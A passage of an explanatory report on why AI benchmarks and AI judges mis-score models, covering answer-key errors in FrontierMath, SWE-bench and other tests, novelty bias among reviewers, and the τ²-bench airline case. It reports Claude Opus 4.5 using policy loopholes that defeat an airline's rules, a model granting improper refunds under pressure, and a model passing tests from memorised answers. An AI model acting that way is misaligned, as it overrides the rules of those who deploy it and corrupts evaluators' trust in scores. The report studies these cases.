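The model also applied sound results where they did not hold. The centre of mass of an exploding shell keeps following the shell's original path until a fragment lands, and the model used this to work out where the fragments landed. But fragments can land at different times, so their landing places do not show where they all were at any single moment. In another problem, three attempts copied a minus sign from a published paper that had calculated a related but different quantity.

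These are real errors, and someone who relied on the answers would get wrong results. But a reader of the original CritPt score of 32% would conclude that the model could not do most of the physics, when its remaining trouble was often with reading the question and checking the conditions.

### FrontierMath and its 147 errors

Mathematics benchmarks can also contain errors, even though mathematical answers don't depend on measurements or conventions about units. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, unpublished problems from professional mathematicians, which Epoch AI produced with funding from OpenAI. A typical problem takes a specialist hours, and the hardest take days. The benchmark's announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems.

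Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* later put the known uncorrected errors at 2% and assumed 10% to be safe. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The final result came in June, when Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported that the new version corrects 135 of the original 350 problems and drops another 12. Those 147 problems are 42% of the original set, about eight times the first estimate.

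The benchmark's design helps explain why the early reviews missed so many errors. A reviewer is unlikely to redo a calculation that takes a specialist several days. The problems are also "guessproof", with answers that are usually large numbers or complicated objects nobody could guess. This protects well against accepting wrong solutions, but it also means that one slip in the problem author's working produces a reference answer that no correct solution will match.

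Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that correcting the problems raised scores "across the board" and left the ranking of models similar. On the old version of Tier 4, the hardest part, GPT-5.2 scored 17% at its highest reasoning setting, according to an Epoch chart in The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives it 32% on the new version but doesn't name the setting. GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems (13%) on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and seems to have risen to 20% on the new one.

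Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro set a record on the old version of the benchmark, with 50% on the easier Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. When the new version came out, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The increase reflects both a newer model and better problems, and separating the two effects would require running the same model on both versions. But 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 had needed correction or removal. If each of them made a correct solver fail, a perfect model would have scored only about 57% on the old version, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% would have been close to the maximum possible score.

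The errors also affected beliefs about how hard the problems were. Epoch had allowed 10% for errors and estimated that another 20% of the problems were probably beyond the models of the time. In fact, more than 30% of the problems were faulty, so faults alone could account for all the problems that had seemed too hard. By December 2026, the best score Epoch listed on the corrected Tier 4 was 100%. A model could hardly get that score if several answer keys were still wrong, unless it had seen the keys.

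Some of the smaller repairs show how zeros arise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 the staff found a fault in the grader for one problem and re-marked old answers to it. Versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro turned out to have solved it. In a public sample problem, several models had been giving the right answer to the question as printed, but the printed question contained a mistake. A few zeros involved no answer at all. When Epoch tested Grok 4 on Tier 4, connection problems affected 8 of the 48 questions, and the evaluation generally counted such cases as failures.

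### Tests that demand an unmentioned name

Testing a program by running it should be more forgiving than comparing answers with a key. SWE-bench Verified, the collection of real programming problems described earlier, is also a cleaned-up version of an older benchmark. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the older benchmark and kept 500.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified later stalled at about 80%, and OpenAI looked into why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the benchmark, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

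In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and required a particular way of writing the solution. One task asks the model to make a diagram tool read the type labels in Python code. The tests try to load a function named `get_annotation`, which the task never mentions, so they crash before checking a working solution that uses another name. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for features that the task didn't ask for. One such task describes a single missing case in a function for finding roots, but its tests come from a larger change that fixed three separate problems. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 7 had other faults.

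The 59.4% is the share of faulty tasks among the 138 audited. The auditors had picked tasks that a strong model found difficult. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, but the true share could be higher because nobody audited the other 362. If correct solutions always failed those 82 tasks, the best possible score would be 83.6%, compared with the leading score of 80.9% at the time.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then examined and ran the code for the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and counted 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI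 withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

The denominator here is the whole public benchmark, though the 445 tasks that passed the filter were not reviewed as closely. Models can also pass broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. By the lower count of broken tasks, only 531 tasks were free of faults, so these models must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests that are too easy, and in others a model may guess what the tests require.

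OpenAI has an interest in showing that its models fail less often than the scores suggest, and it uses these scores in decisions about safety and deployment. But its examples are specific and the code and tests are public, so others can check them.

### Older benchmarks and a repaired exam

Machine-learning tests have long had faulty answer keys. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, estimated that at least 6% of the labels were wrong in the standard test images of ImageNet, a photograph collection long used to compare image-recognition systems. Gema and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and published them as MMLU-Redux. They estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions contained an error. In virology, they found errors in 57% of the questions they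 analysed.

Even a few per cent of bad questions can hide large differences between models that get nearly everything else right. GSM8K is a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. On the original version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the older Llama 405B each made 45 errors. Vendrow and colleagues (2025) then removed or corrected the faulty problems. On the resulting version, GSM8K-Platinum, Claude made 2 errors and Llama made 17, about eight times as many.

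*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorted all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which covers physics and other subjects, into three groups. It accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not establish whether the question and answer were valid for the remaining 689. Some of the revised questions needed a fix only to the published explanation, which does not affect scores, so fewer than 1,143 of them had faulty keys.

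One revised question concerns a way of speeding up language models in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it. The large model accepts each drafted word with probability min(1, P/Q), where P and Q are the probabilities that the large and small models assign to the word. The question is what the expected acceptance rate would be if both were the same model. In that case P equals Q, so the rate is exactly 1. The answer in the original key was less than 1, because its author was thinking of tiny numerical differences between the routines that do the calculations on a graphics chip.

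The revision raised the tested models' scores by about 8 to 12 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 14% to 52% on those questions. This is strong evidence that the old versions were holding scores down, but Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba used AI models to find suspicious questions and suggest repairs. If some repairs moved the answer key towards a mistake that models commonly make, scores would rise for the wrong reason. Human experts made the final decision on every question, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

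### The river that nobody could cross

The best-known dispute over a faulty test began in June 2025, when Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave models increasingly large puzzles and reported that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Many readers took this as proof that the models did not really reason.

In one of the four puzzles, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In the larger versions, the boat held three people. A program followed the moves the model listed and checked whether everyone got across.

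This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Whenever there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be with their own agent, so each bank holds only complete pairs. The first trip that takes agents across carries at most three of them and leaves at least three pairs behind. The rule then allows only a complete pair to bring the boat back (or all the agents who have crossed, which undoes the progress), so the starting bank now has at least four pairs. The next trip can take only one pair, and the return trip brings one back. To finish, all the remaining agents would have to leave at once, but there are always at least four of them and the boat holds three. With five pairs, the same steps leave only three agents to take across at the end, and they fit.

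A model that replied "this is impossible" would therefore have scored zero despite being right. Alex Lawsen pointed out the problem within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply that lists the AI model Claude Opus as first author. Lawsen later said the reply had started as a joke and contained mistakes, but its point about the river was correct.

Defenders of the original conclusion correctly pointed out that the impossible puzzles don't explain every failure, because the models had already failed on much smaller versions that can be solved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a different puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, when it took 31 moves, but it failed at the river crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11.

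Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only river crossings that have a solution, models easily solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still began to fail at around eight discs, even when they could work in smaller steps. The number of pairs is evidently a poor measure of a river crossing's difficulty, since a larger boat makes the solution long but repetitive. The failures at three pairs were real model errors, but the zeros for six or more pairs were a scoring mistake and should not have been included in the curve that seemed to show a collapse.

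### Wrong answers that pass

Evaluators also accept incorrect work, so adding a few points to every published score would be a mistake. An evaluator that rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones scores weak models too high and strong models too low. It would give 26% to a model that is right 20% of the time, and 82% to a model that is right 90% of the time.

SWE-Bench Pro has both kinds of fault. In some of its tasks, the tests check only part of what the task asks for, so an incomplete repair can pass. The AI-assisted review found this fault in 4.1% of the benchmark and the engineers found it in 9.4%, the largest difference between the two methods. Tests that are too weak may be harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to complain about a task that models pass.

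A model can also pass a test by remembering the answer. All the leading models that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified, whose problems and solutions are on the public internet. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a setting named `edit_only`, which the task description does not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the name from the release notes for a later version of the software. A programmer who solved the stated problem without knowing that name would have failed the tests.

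Most audits begin with answers marked as failures, so they are poorly suited to finding wrong answers that were accepted. If auditors reread only rejected answers, their corrections can hardly lower a score. Ansari and colleagues reviewed rejected answers in four physics benchmarks, but their audit did not review the 252 answers that the original evaluators had accepted.

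## Why do people and AI judges reject good answers that are new to them?

An evaluator who cannot check an answer usually judges it by how closely it resembles answers already known to be good. Redmond's double take at move 37 was this kind of reaction. Judging by resemblance is useful while most unfamiliar answers are wrong, but it becomes unreliable if the system producing them improves and the evaluator doesn't notice.

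### When it makes sense to reject strange answers

Suppose a system is right on a share *q* of its answers. Some of its right answers look strange to the evaluator, a share *s*, and so do some of its wrong ones, a share *t*. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a strange-looking answer is right is

*qs* / (*qs* + (1 − *q*)*t*).

Suppose a weak system gives 1,000 answers, 200 of them right. If 4% of the right answers and half of the wrong ones look strange, the evaluator sees 8 strange answers that are right and 400 that are wrong. An evaluator who rejects all the strange answers unread will be correct about 98% of them.

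If a much stronger system gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and the other two shares stay the same, the evaluator sees 38 strange answers that are right and 25 that are wrong. About 60% of the strange answers are now right, so rejecting them all is wrong more often than not. The true figure could be even higher, since a stronger system probably makes fewer obvious blunders and finds more unexpected solutions.

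An evaluator who rejects strange answers without checking them cannot discover this change. Each rejection adds another failure to the record, which seems to confirm that strange answers are bad.

Checking strange answers can be better than rejecting them all, even when only 2% of them are good. If a good answer is worth 100 times the effort of checking one answer, then checking them all yields value worth about twice the effort.

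### Reviewers of research proposals

Scientists who review grant proposals cannot check the results, because the work has not been done yet. To study how they judge proposals, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues helped run a real grant competition at an American medical school, described in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016). They randomly assigned 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 reviews. The reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them.

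A librarian described each proposal with keywords from the standard medical index, and the researchers measured novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in about 21 million earlier articles. After adjusting for the topic, the author's record and features of the text, the researchers estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one. But a little novelty raised scores, and the penalty fell mostly on the most novel fifth of the proposals.

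That estimate is less reliable than it looks. The researchers could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, and they acknowledge that very novel proposals may have had worse prospects. The estimate also uses only the 689 reviews with enough information about the author. At about 14 reviews per proposal, that is roughly 50 proposals, which is few for a model that adjusts for every keyword. Without the adjustments, the penalty shrinks to 0.25 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A summary of an earlier version by Boudreau and colleagues gives a more modest figure, a drop of 4.5 percentile points in a proposal's expected rank for each standard deviation of novelty.

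The random assignment gives much better evidence for a separate finding, that reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. Reviewers who had never published on this group of diseases gave scores 0.37 points higher than those who had, and scores rose by about one point between the reviewers whose expertise was closest to a proposal and those furthest from it. Boudreau and colleagues think experts notice more of a proposal's faults. Knowing a subject well is different from finding an idea familiar, so a specialist may be the best person to find a mistake in a proposal and still undervalue an approach that nobody in the field has tried.

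### What happens to novel papers later

Published papers let us compare an early verdict with a later one. *Bias against novelty in science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2016) tracked citations to 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. It counted an article as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier article had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs of journals from distant fields. Only 11% of the articles made any new combination. The study classed the most novel 1% in each field as "highly novel".

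Highly novel papers were less likely than ordinary ones to be among the most cited in their first three years, but more likely from the fourth year on. Over the full period, their odds of reaching the top 1% of their field were 40% higher. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to show an advantage. Novel papers did particularly well in other fields and not necessarily in their own. They also appeared in journals whose Impact Factor (how often other articles cite a journal's recent ones) was 18% lower than that of comparable papers.

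Citations measure influence, not correctness, but these papers did worse on this measure early on than they did later, so the early citation counts undervalued them. The lower standing of the journals is harder to interpret, because leading journals may have rejected the papers or the authors may not have submitted them there.

The early readers were still being reasonable. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of becoming a major success, a highly novel paper with 40% higher odds has about a 1.4% chance. Anyone who predicted that each highly novel paper would fall short of major success would have been right nearly every time, but the field would have been slow to recognise some of its most important work.

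### Evidence that reviewers like novelty

Other evidence suggests that journals are not generally biased against new ideas. Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, examined peer review at a group of journals. At the top journal, reviewers neither favoured nor disfavoured novel manuscripts, while editors strongly favoured them, even among manuscripts of similar quality. Wadley, writing for Michigan News, reports that reviewers disagreed no more about the more novel manuscripts than about the others. The overall preference was for novel work well situated in the existing literature.

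In that study, novelty was also not strongly linked to a manuscript's later citations, which is hard to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues. A 2022 Information Matters essay, based on about 700,000 publications, reports that more novel papers took longer to get through the journals' process. Reviewers may have been suspicious of these papers, or just careful with them.

The studies may differ partly because a finished paper contains methods and results that reviewers can check, while a proposal contains only a plan. Reviewers should depend less on resemblance to familiar work when they have something to check. The preference for novel work with clear links to earlier research fits this explanation, because those links give reviewers a familiar place to start. The layout from Krenn's student lacked such a starting point.

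Researchers have used laboratory experiments to look for a more basic dislike of new ideas. In *The Bias Against Creativity*, Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo (2010) asked 140 students to write a short essay. Half had to argue that every problem has more than one correct solution, and half that every problem has only one. All then rated an idea for a running shoe whose fabric changes thickness to cool the foot and prevent blisters. A separate group had already rated the idea as creative and practical. On a scale of 1 to 7, the students who had argued for a single correct solution rated its creativity at 5.06 on average, compared with 5.76 for the others.

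The two groups expressed equally positive attitudes to creativity when asked directly, but the first group showed more negative associations on a test that measures how quickly people pair words such as "novel" with pleasant or unpleasant words. In a smaller experiment with 73 people, making some participants uncertain whether they would win extra money produced a similar pattern.

The essay task is relevant because answer keys also tend to encourage the belief that a problem has only one correct solution. But the students rated one shoe, had no stake in the outcome, and on average still called it creative. The experiment shows that a small change in an evaluator's frame of mind can lower a rating, but not that experts with a reason to look carefully would reject a good idea.

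### Doctors and advice from AI

Radiologists can compare an AI system's advice with the scan in front of them. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess cases with and without a system's predictions, and found that the predictions did not consistently improve their diagnoses. One reason was that the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own information. They also treated the two as separate evidence, although both came largely from the same image, so they could be too confident when the system agreed with them.

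Ignoring an individual warning can be reasonable, even though underweighting good advice is a mistake. Lång and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, studied 429 women in Sweden whose breast cancer was found between two rounds of screening. They ran an AI system on the earlier screening images, which radiologists had passed as clear, and it gave 143 of the women its highest risk score. Two radiologists reviewed the cases and found that in 83 of those 143, the system had marked the right place and at least a slight sign of the cancer was already visible.

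So in about a fifth of these cancers, the system's mark was correct even though it would have seemed a false alarm at the time. But the system gives its highest score to roughly one in ten women screened. If 2 in every 1,000 women develop such a cancer, the system would flag about 100 women per 1,000 and correctly locate about 0.4 of these cancers, or one for every 250 women flagged. A radiologist who dismissed a mark after seeing nothing suspicious would nearly always be right. But whether to act on the marks depends on how the harm of one missed cancer compares with that of 250 further examinations, which the percentage of correct dismissals doesn't measure.

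### AI judges and probable text

Language models have their own version of familiarity, and researchers can measure it from the probabilities that a model gives to the successive pieces of a text. The text's perplexity is a summary of how unexpected it was to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability).

If the model gave every piece of the text a probability of one in five, the perplexity is 5, and if it gave every piece one in fifty, it is 50. Low perplexity means the text is close to what the model would have written.

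*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), by Wataoka and colleagues, sorted pairs of responses by the difference in their perplexity and recorded which one the judge chose. Nearly all the models tended to choose the response with the lower perplexity, several of them more strongly than human judges had on the same kind of comparison. They did so whether or not they had written the response. This offers a simple explanation for the earlier finding that AI judges favour their own outputs, since a model's own text usually has a low perplexity for that model.

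Later work found this explanation incomplete. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared judges' own outputs with other models' outputs of similar perplexity. Among the most predictable texts, judges still favoured their own, clearly on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no preference) and barely on medical conversations (1.03). The comparison was unreliable for less predictable texts because few of the judges' own outputs were in that range. On programming tasks, the preference was stronger (1.88) for outputs that the judge identified as its own.

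*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested judges on pairs of answers in different languages. The correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4, so differences in perplexity explain roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the judges' preferences. Even when the difference in perplexity was the same, one judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one. Evidently, an answer can be unfamiliar in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

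A preference for probable text may also be justified. If good answers are more predictable than bad ones, a judge that favours predictable answers is using the same sensible rule as the evaluator in the Bayes example. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure of self-preference can count a justified preference as bias, because a model may give its own answers higher scores when they really are better. The paper corrects for this by subtracting an independent estimate of each answer's quality from the judge's score. Without such an estimate, nobody can tell how much of the preference for familiar text is unjustified, either in a judge's scores or in the human preference data used to train reward models.

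A judge can also accept a bad answer because it resembles a good one. Gupta and Joshi describe attacks in which the response is only a single symbol or a stock phrase that often opens a chain of reasoning. The phrases contain no answer, but they look like the start of a good one. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses as correct, while OpenAI's o1 accepted only 6.0%.

### Judges that solve the problem themselves

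A judge without a reference answer can try to solve the problem and compare answers, but the verdict is then only as reliable as the judge's own solution.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested this with 15 language models, each acting as both solver and judge. The problems covered mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, and all had known answers that the judges could not see. Every model attempted each problem 64 times, and the researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the average share of correct attempts.

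Gupta and Joshi report that the judges in this study rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. The judges caught wrong answers about as often on hard problems as on easy ones.

Zhou and colleagues then used another AI model to look for mistakes in the written reasoning behind GPT-4o's verdicts. In 39.1% of the false rejections in the hard set, the judge had made an error in its own solution and then marked down an answer for disagreeing with it. This leaves more than half of the false rejections unexplained, though the model that checked the reasoning may have missed some mistakes.

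A judge that is confident in a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question can do worse than chance. Suppose the options are A, B and C, the correct answer is A, and the judge is confident that it is B. The judge rejects every response that chooses A. If the wrong responses are split equally between B and C, it accepts half of them because they match its own mistake. Tossing a coin would also accept half of the wrong responses, but it would accept half of the right ones too. On some hard reasoning problems, the judges in the study scored below chance, and Zhou and colleagues give this as the reason.

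The AI judges accepted correct answers from strong models slightly more often than those from weak ones, but they were much worse at catching strong models' errors. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradict themselves or make basic arithmetic mistakes, while strong models tend to make an early mistake and then reason consistently from it, so their wrong answers look like correct solutions.

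To keep the comparison fair to weaker solvers, Zhou and colleagues included only correct answers to problems that every model had solved at least once. This excluded the most important cases, the problems that only the strongest model could solve, because a weaker judge would be most likely to reject a right answer to those.

Better judges helped a lot on problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, however, the judges' average accuracy across right and wrong answers levelled off at around 65%, even as they got better at solving problems themselves. The models in the study are much weaker than those of late 2026, so today's judges would probably have less trouble with the same problems. But they should still have difficulty judging answers to problems they can't solve.

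### When the judge has the answer key

A judge with a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem, but it still has to recognise when two answers are the same. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, tested how well judges do this on Omni-MATH, a collection of 4,428 problems from mathematical olympiads and other contests. They repaired many of the problem statements and set aside 247 problems that were unsuitable for automatic grading. Two AI judges then graded answers to the remaining 4,181: Omni-Judge, a small model that the benchmark's makers had trained for this job, and the more capable GPT-5 mini.

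The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these disagreements and found that 14 came from faults in the benchmark. With those excluded, Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the disagreements, mostly because it misjudged whether two answers were equivalent.

In one problem, the task is to arrange the numbers from 1 to *n* so that a certain sum is as small as possible. The answer key gives the result as a sum, adding the smaller of *n* + 1 − *i* and 2*i* − 1 for every *i* from 1 to *n*. GPT-5 gave a formula instead: *n*(*n* + 1)/3, rounded up. For *n* = 4, the key's sum is 1 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 7, and the formula gives 20/3, which rounds up to 7. The mathematicians confirmed that the two agree for every *n*. Omni-Judge rejected the formula because the expressions "differ in their mathematical structures" and only one of them involved rounding. GPT-5's answer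 is arguably better, since the reader doesn't have to add up *n* terms.

Omni-Judge also rejected (3 + √93)/6 where the key had 1/2 + √93/6. This is much the same mistake PHYBench's program made with the rope problem, even though a language model is supposed to be more flexible.

The 96.4% figure covers only the answers on which the judges disagreed and includes wrong answers that Omni-Judge accepted, so it is not a false rejection rate. The two judges' scores for GPT-5 differ by just over one percentage point, or about 44 answers, so Omni-Judge must have been stricter in about 190 of the 338 disagreements and more lenient in about 150. The mistakes largely cancelled out in GPT-5's score, but not in every model's. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.4% with Omni-Judge and 89.9% with GPT-5 mini, and the higher score moved it into first place, ahead of Kimi K2 Thinking. Its score was 12 points lower with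 Omni-Judge on the hardest quarter of the problems, but only about 3 points lower on the easiest.

Most of GPT-5 mini's mistakes, by contrast, happened because it followed the answer key when the key was wrong. One problem was to find all pairs of positive whole numbers *m* and *n* for which *mn* − 1 divides *m*² + *n*². The key lists four pairs. GPT-5 described an infinite family of pairs, which includes 9 and 2 (9 × 2 − 1 = 17, which divides 81 + 4 = 85). GPT-5 mini marked this answer wrong because the extra pairs were not in the key. Omni-Judge accepted it, but only because GPT-5's answer included the key's four pairs.

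Both judges did poorly on types of answers that the answer key didn't cover. For 28 problems with missing diagrams, GPT-5 replied that it could not solve the problem without the diagram, and the researchers confirmed that necessary information was missing. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge marked 27 wrong.

A panel of AI judges would catch some of these errors, since one judge may recognise an equivalence that another misses. But Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models made such similar mistakes that their combined verdict was worth only about two independent votes. Most judges on such a panel can reject a good answer for the same reason that Sylvester's three commentators approved a bad move.

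## When is an unexpected solution a success, and when does it break the rules?

A proof or a corrected answer key can show that a rejected answer was right, but only if people agree on what the answer was supposed to achieve. The best-known disagreement about this comes from a test in which AI models work for an imaginary airline.

### The upgrade that the test did not expect

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built the original version of the test at the software company Sierra and describe it in *τ-bench*. An agent (a model that can act through software tools) chats with a customer played by another language model. The agent has a written company policy and can read and change a database of reservations. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the one final state that the task's author marked as correct, and checks that the agent told the customer any required facts.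 The conversation can take any course, but the method only works if each task has a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues tried to ensure this by running trials and rewording the customer's instructions until they saw no ambiguity.

In November 2025 Anthropic ran its new model, Claude Opus 4.5, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In one scenario, a distressed customer with a basic economy ticket, the cheapest kind, needs to fly two days later. The policy forbids changes to basic economy flights, so the expected response is a refusal. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reproduces the model's reasoning, which starts with the ban and then turns to another rule that lets every reservation, including basic economy, change cabin. Tickets in the higher cabins can change flights, so the customer could pay to upgrade and then move the flight. The benchmark scored this solution as a failure.

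Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a long report on the model's testing, makes the case look less innocent. The model's plan sometimes included moving the customer back to the cheap cabin afterwards. It found a second loophole, cancelling the reservation and booking a new one, on the grounds that this was not a "modification". Nobody had told it to look for loopholes. It seems to have acted out of sympathy, and its reasoning included the words "This is heartbreaking" when a customer had to rebook after a death in the family.

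An agent that did nothing could have passed the same kind of task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that such an agent gets full marks when the correct outcome is an unchanged database and the customer needs no particular information. A do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks in the original τ-bench.

### Three standards for the same act

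Anthropic has both defended the solution and expressed concern about it. Its launch post calls the upgrade "insightful (and legitimate)" and says it was graded as a failure because the benchmark's designers hadn't anticipated it. Anthropic's engineers call it a better solution for the user in their guide to evaluations. But the system card describes it as a route to "an outcome the policy was designed to prevent" and notes a gap between the letter and the spirit of instructions. The launch post also says that in other contexts this could count as reward hacking, or specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the wording of a rule or a scoring formula while defeating its purpose.

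Reward hacking usually raises a model's score, but this behaviour lowered it. If Opus 4.5 exploited anything, it was the airline's policy, to help the customer.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz sides with the model. Mowshowitz would expect a human agent who knew of the option to offer it, and has had airline staff do so. Mowshowitz argues that an AI should obey the spirit of a rule if instructed to, but that otherwise an airline that dislikes the result should "Fix the rule."

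However, the literal reading would also allow something no airline would intend. The airline policy that Yao and colleagues published lets business-class passengers cancel at any time, while most others need insurance and a qualifying reason. By Opus 4.5's reasoning, anyone with a cheap ticket could upgrade to business class, cancel a minute later and collect a refund. The restrictions on cancelling would then apply only to people who could not afford the upgrade for that minute.

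The intended purpose is also hard to determine. In the example that Yao and colleagues use to introduce their test, a customer with a basic economy ticket wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles. The agent explains that it can't change the flight, but offers to cancel and rebook because the customer booked less than 24 hours ago. They present this as good service. The customer gets what the ban on changes seems to rule out, but the policy openly allows this, since anyone may cancel within 24 hours of booking. Anthropic does not specify whether the cancellations in its second loophole met that condition, and any that did were hardly loopholes.

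The airline is fictional, so nobody can check what it wanted, and real airlines differ. Southwest's *I want to change my flight* tells customers that Basic fares cannot be changed and that they must upgrade first, the solution the benchmark marked wrong. According to Kemmis, Luthi and Harris, in *Basic Economy vs. Main Cabin*, Delta does not allow paid upgrades from its cheapest fare, and United allows no changes without cancelling. They say airlines use these fares to attract people with a low price, then make the experience unpleasant enough that customers pay for something better. On the routes they compared, the better ticket cost about $90 to $110 more. Such an airline wants customers to pay that to move a flight, but does not want them to upgrade, move the flight and then take the money back.

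| What the agent does | Letter of the policy | Purpose of the ban on changes | Customer's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Kept | Served | Not served |
| Upgrades, then moves the flight | Kept | Served if the airline wants to sell upgrades, defeated if it wants fixed bookings | Served, at a price |
| Upgrades, moves the flight, downgrades | Kept | Defeated | Served more cheaply, if the airline refunds the difference |
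| Cancels and rebooks within 24 hours | Kept | Acceptable to the test's designers | Served |

People who disagree about Opus 4.5 mostly agree on the facts but judge them by different standards. Anthropic's engineers go by the customer's interest, Mowshowitz goes by the letter of the rules, and the benchmark's scoring is based on what its designers thought the rules were for.

Anthropic also reworded the policy to make clear that the airline wanted to prevent every way of changing a flight, not only direct changes, and the model stopped using the loopholes. This is evidence against the suspicion that the model was determined to get around the airline's wishes. It also means that the model needed the purpose spelled out, although Anthropic thought the original intent was apparent. A company that deploys such an agent has to state the purpose of its rules or accept that the agent may sometimes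 act in ways the company didn't expect.

The customer's interest cannot be the whole standard either, because an agent that gives away refunds would meet it. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar scores on the benchmark, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in and grant the customer an improper credit, refund or upgrade.

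Kirgis and colleagues also discuss the objection that "a win is a win", meaning that any success by an unforeseen shortcut is evidence of capability. They reply that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will behave in use. Both points apply to Opus 4.5. The upgrade route took several steps of planning and a close reading of the policy, an ability that a score of zero doesn't reflect. But an airline deciding whether to put the model on its help desk would still want to know about the loopholes, and it couldn't learn about them from a pass.

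### Failures that were only grading faults

Most disputed failures in agent tests don't raise such questions. Anthropic corrected the airline tasks to address the loopholes and several other setup and grading problems. Opus 4.5's score rose from 70.1% to 87.8%, and the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 70% to 77.4%, so two models that had looked equal were about ten points apart on the corrected tasks. Anthropic does not break down the gains by cause, so there is no basis for crediting all 17.7 points of Opus 4.5's gain to clever upgrades.

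CORE-Bench, a benchmark from Princeton researchers, has agents reproduce the results of scientific papers from the papers' code and data. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it and later 95%. Anthropic's guide mentions both grading bugs and a less restrictive scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions), but reports the rise as one jump. Sayash Kapoor, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, separates the two:

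| Change | Score before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| New scaffold, same grading | 42% → 78% | 36 points |
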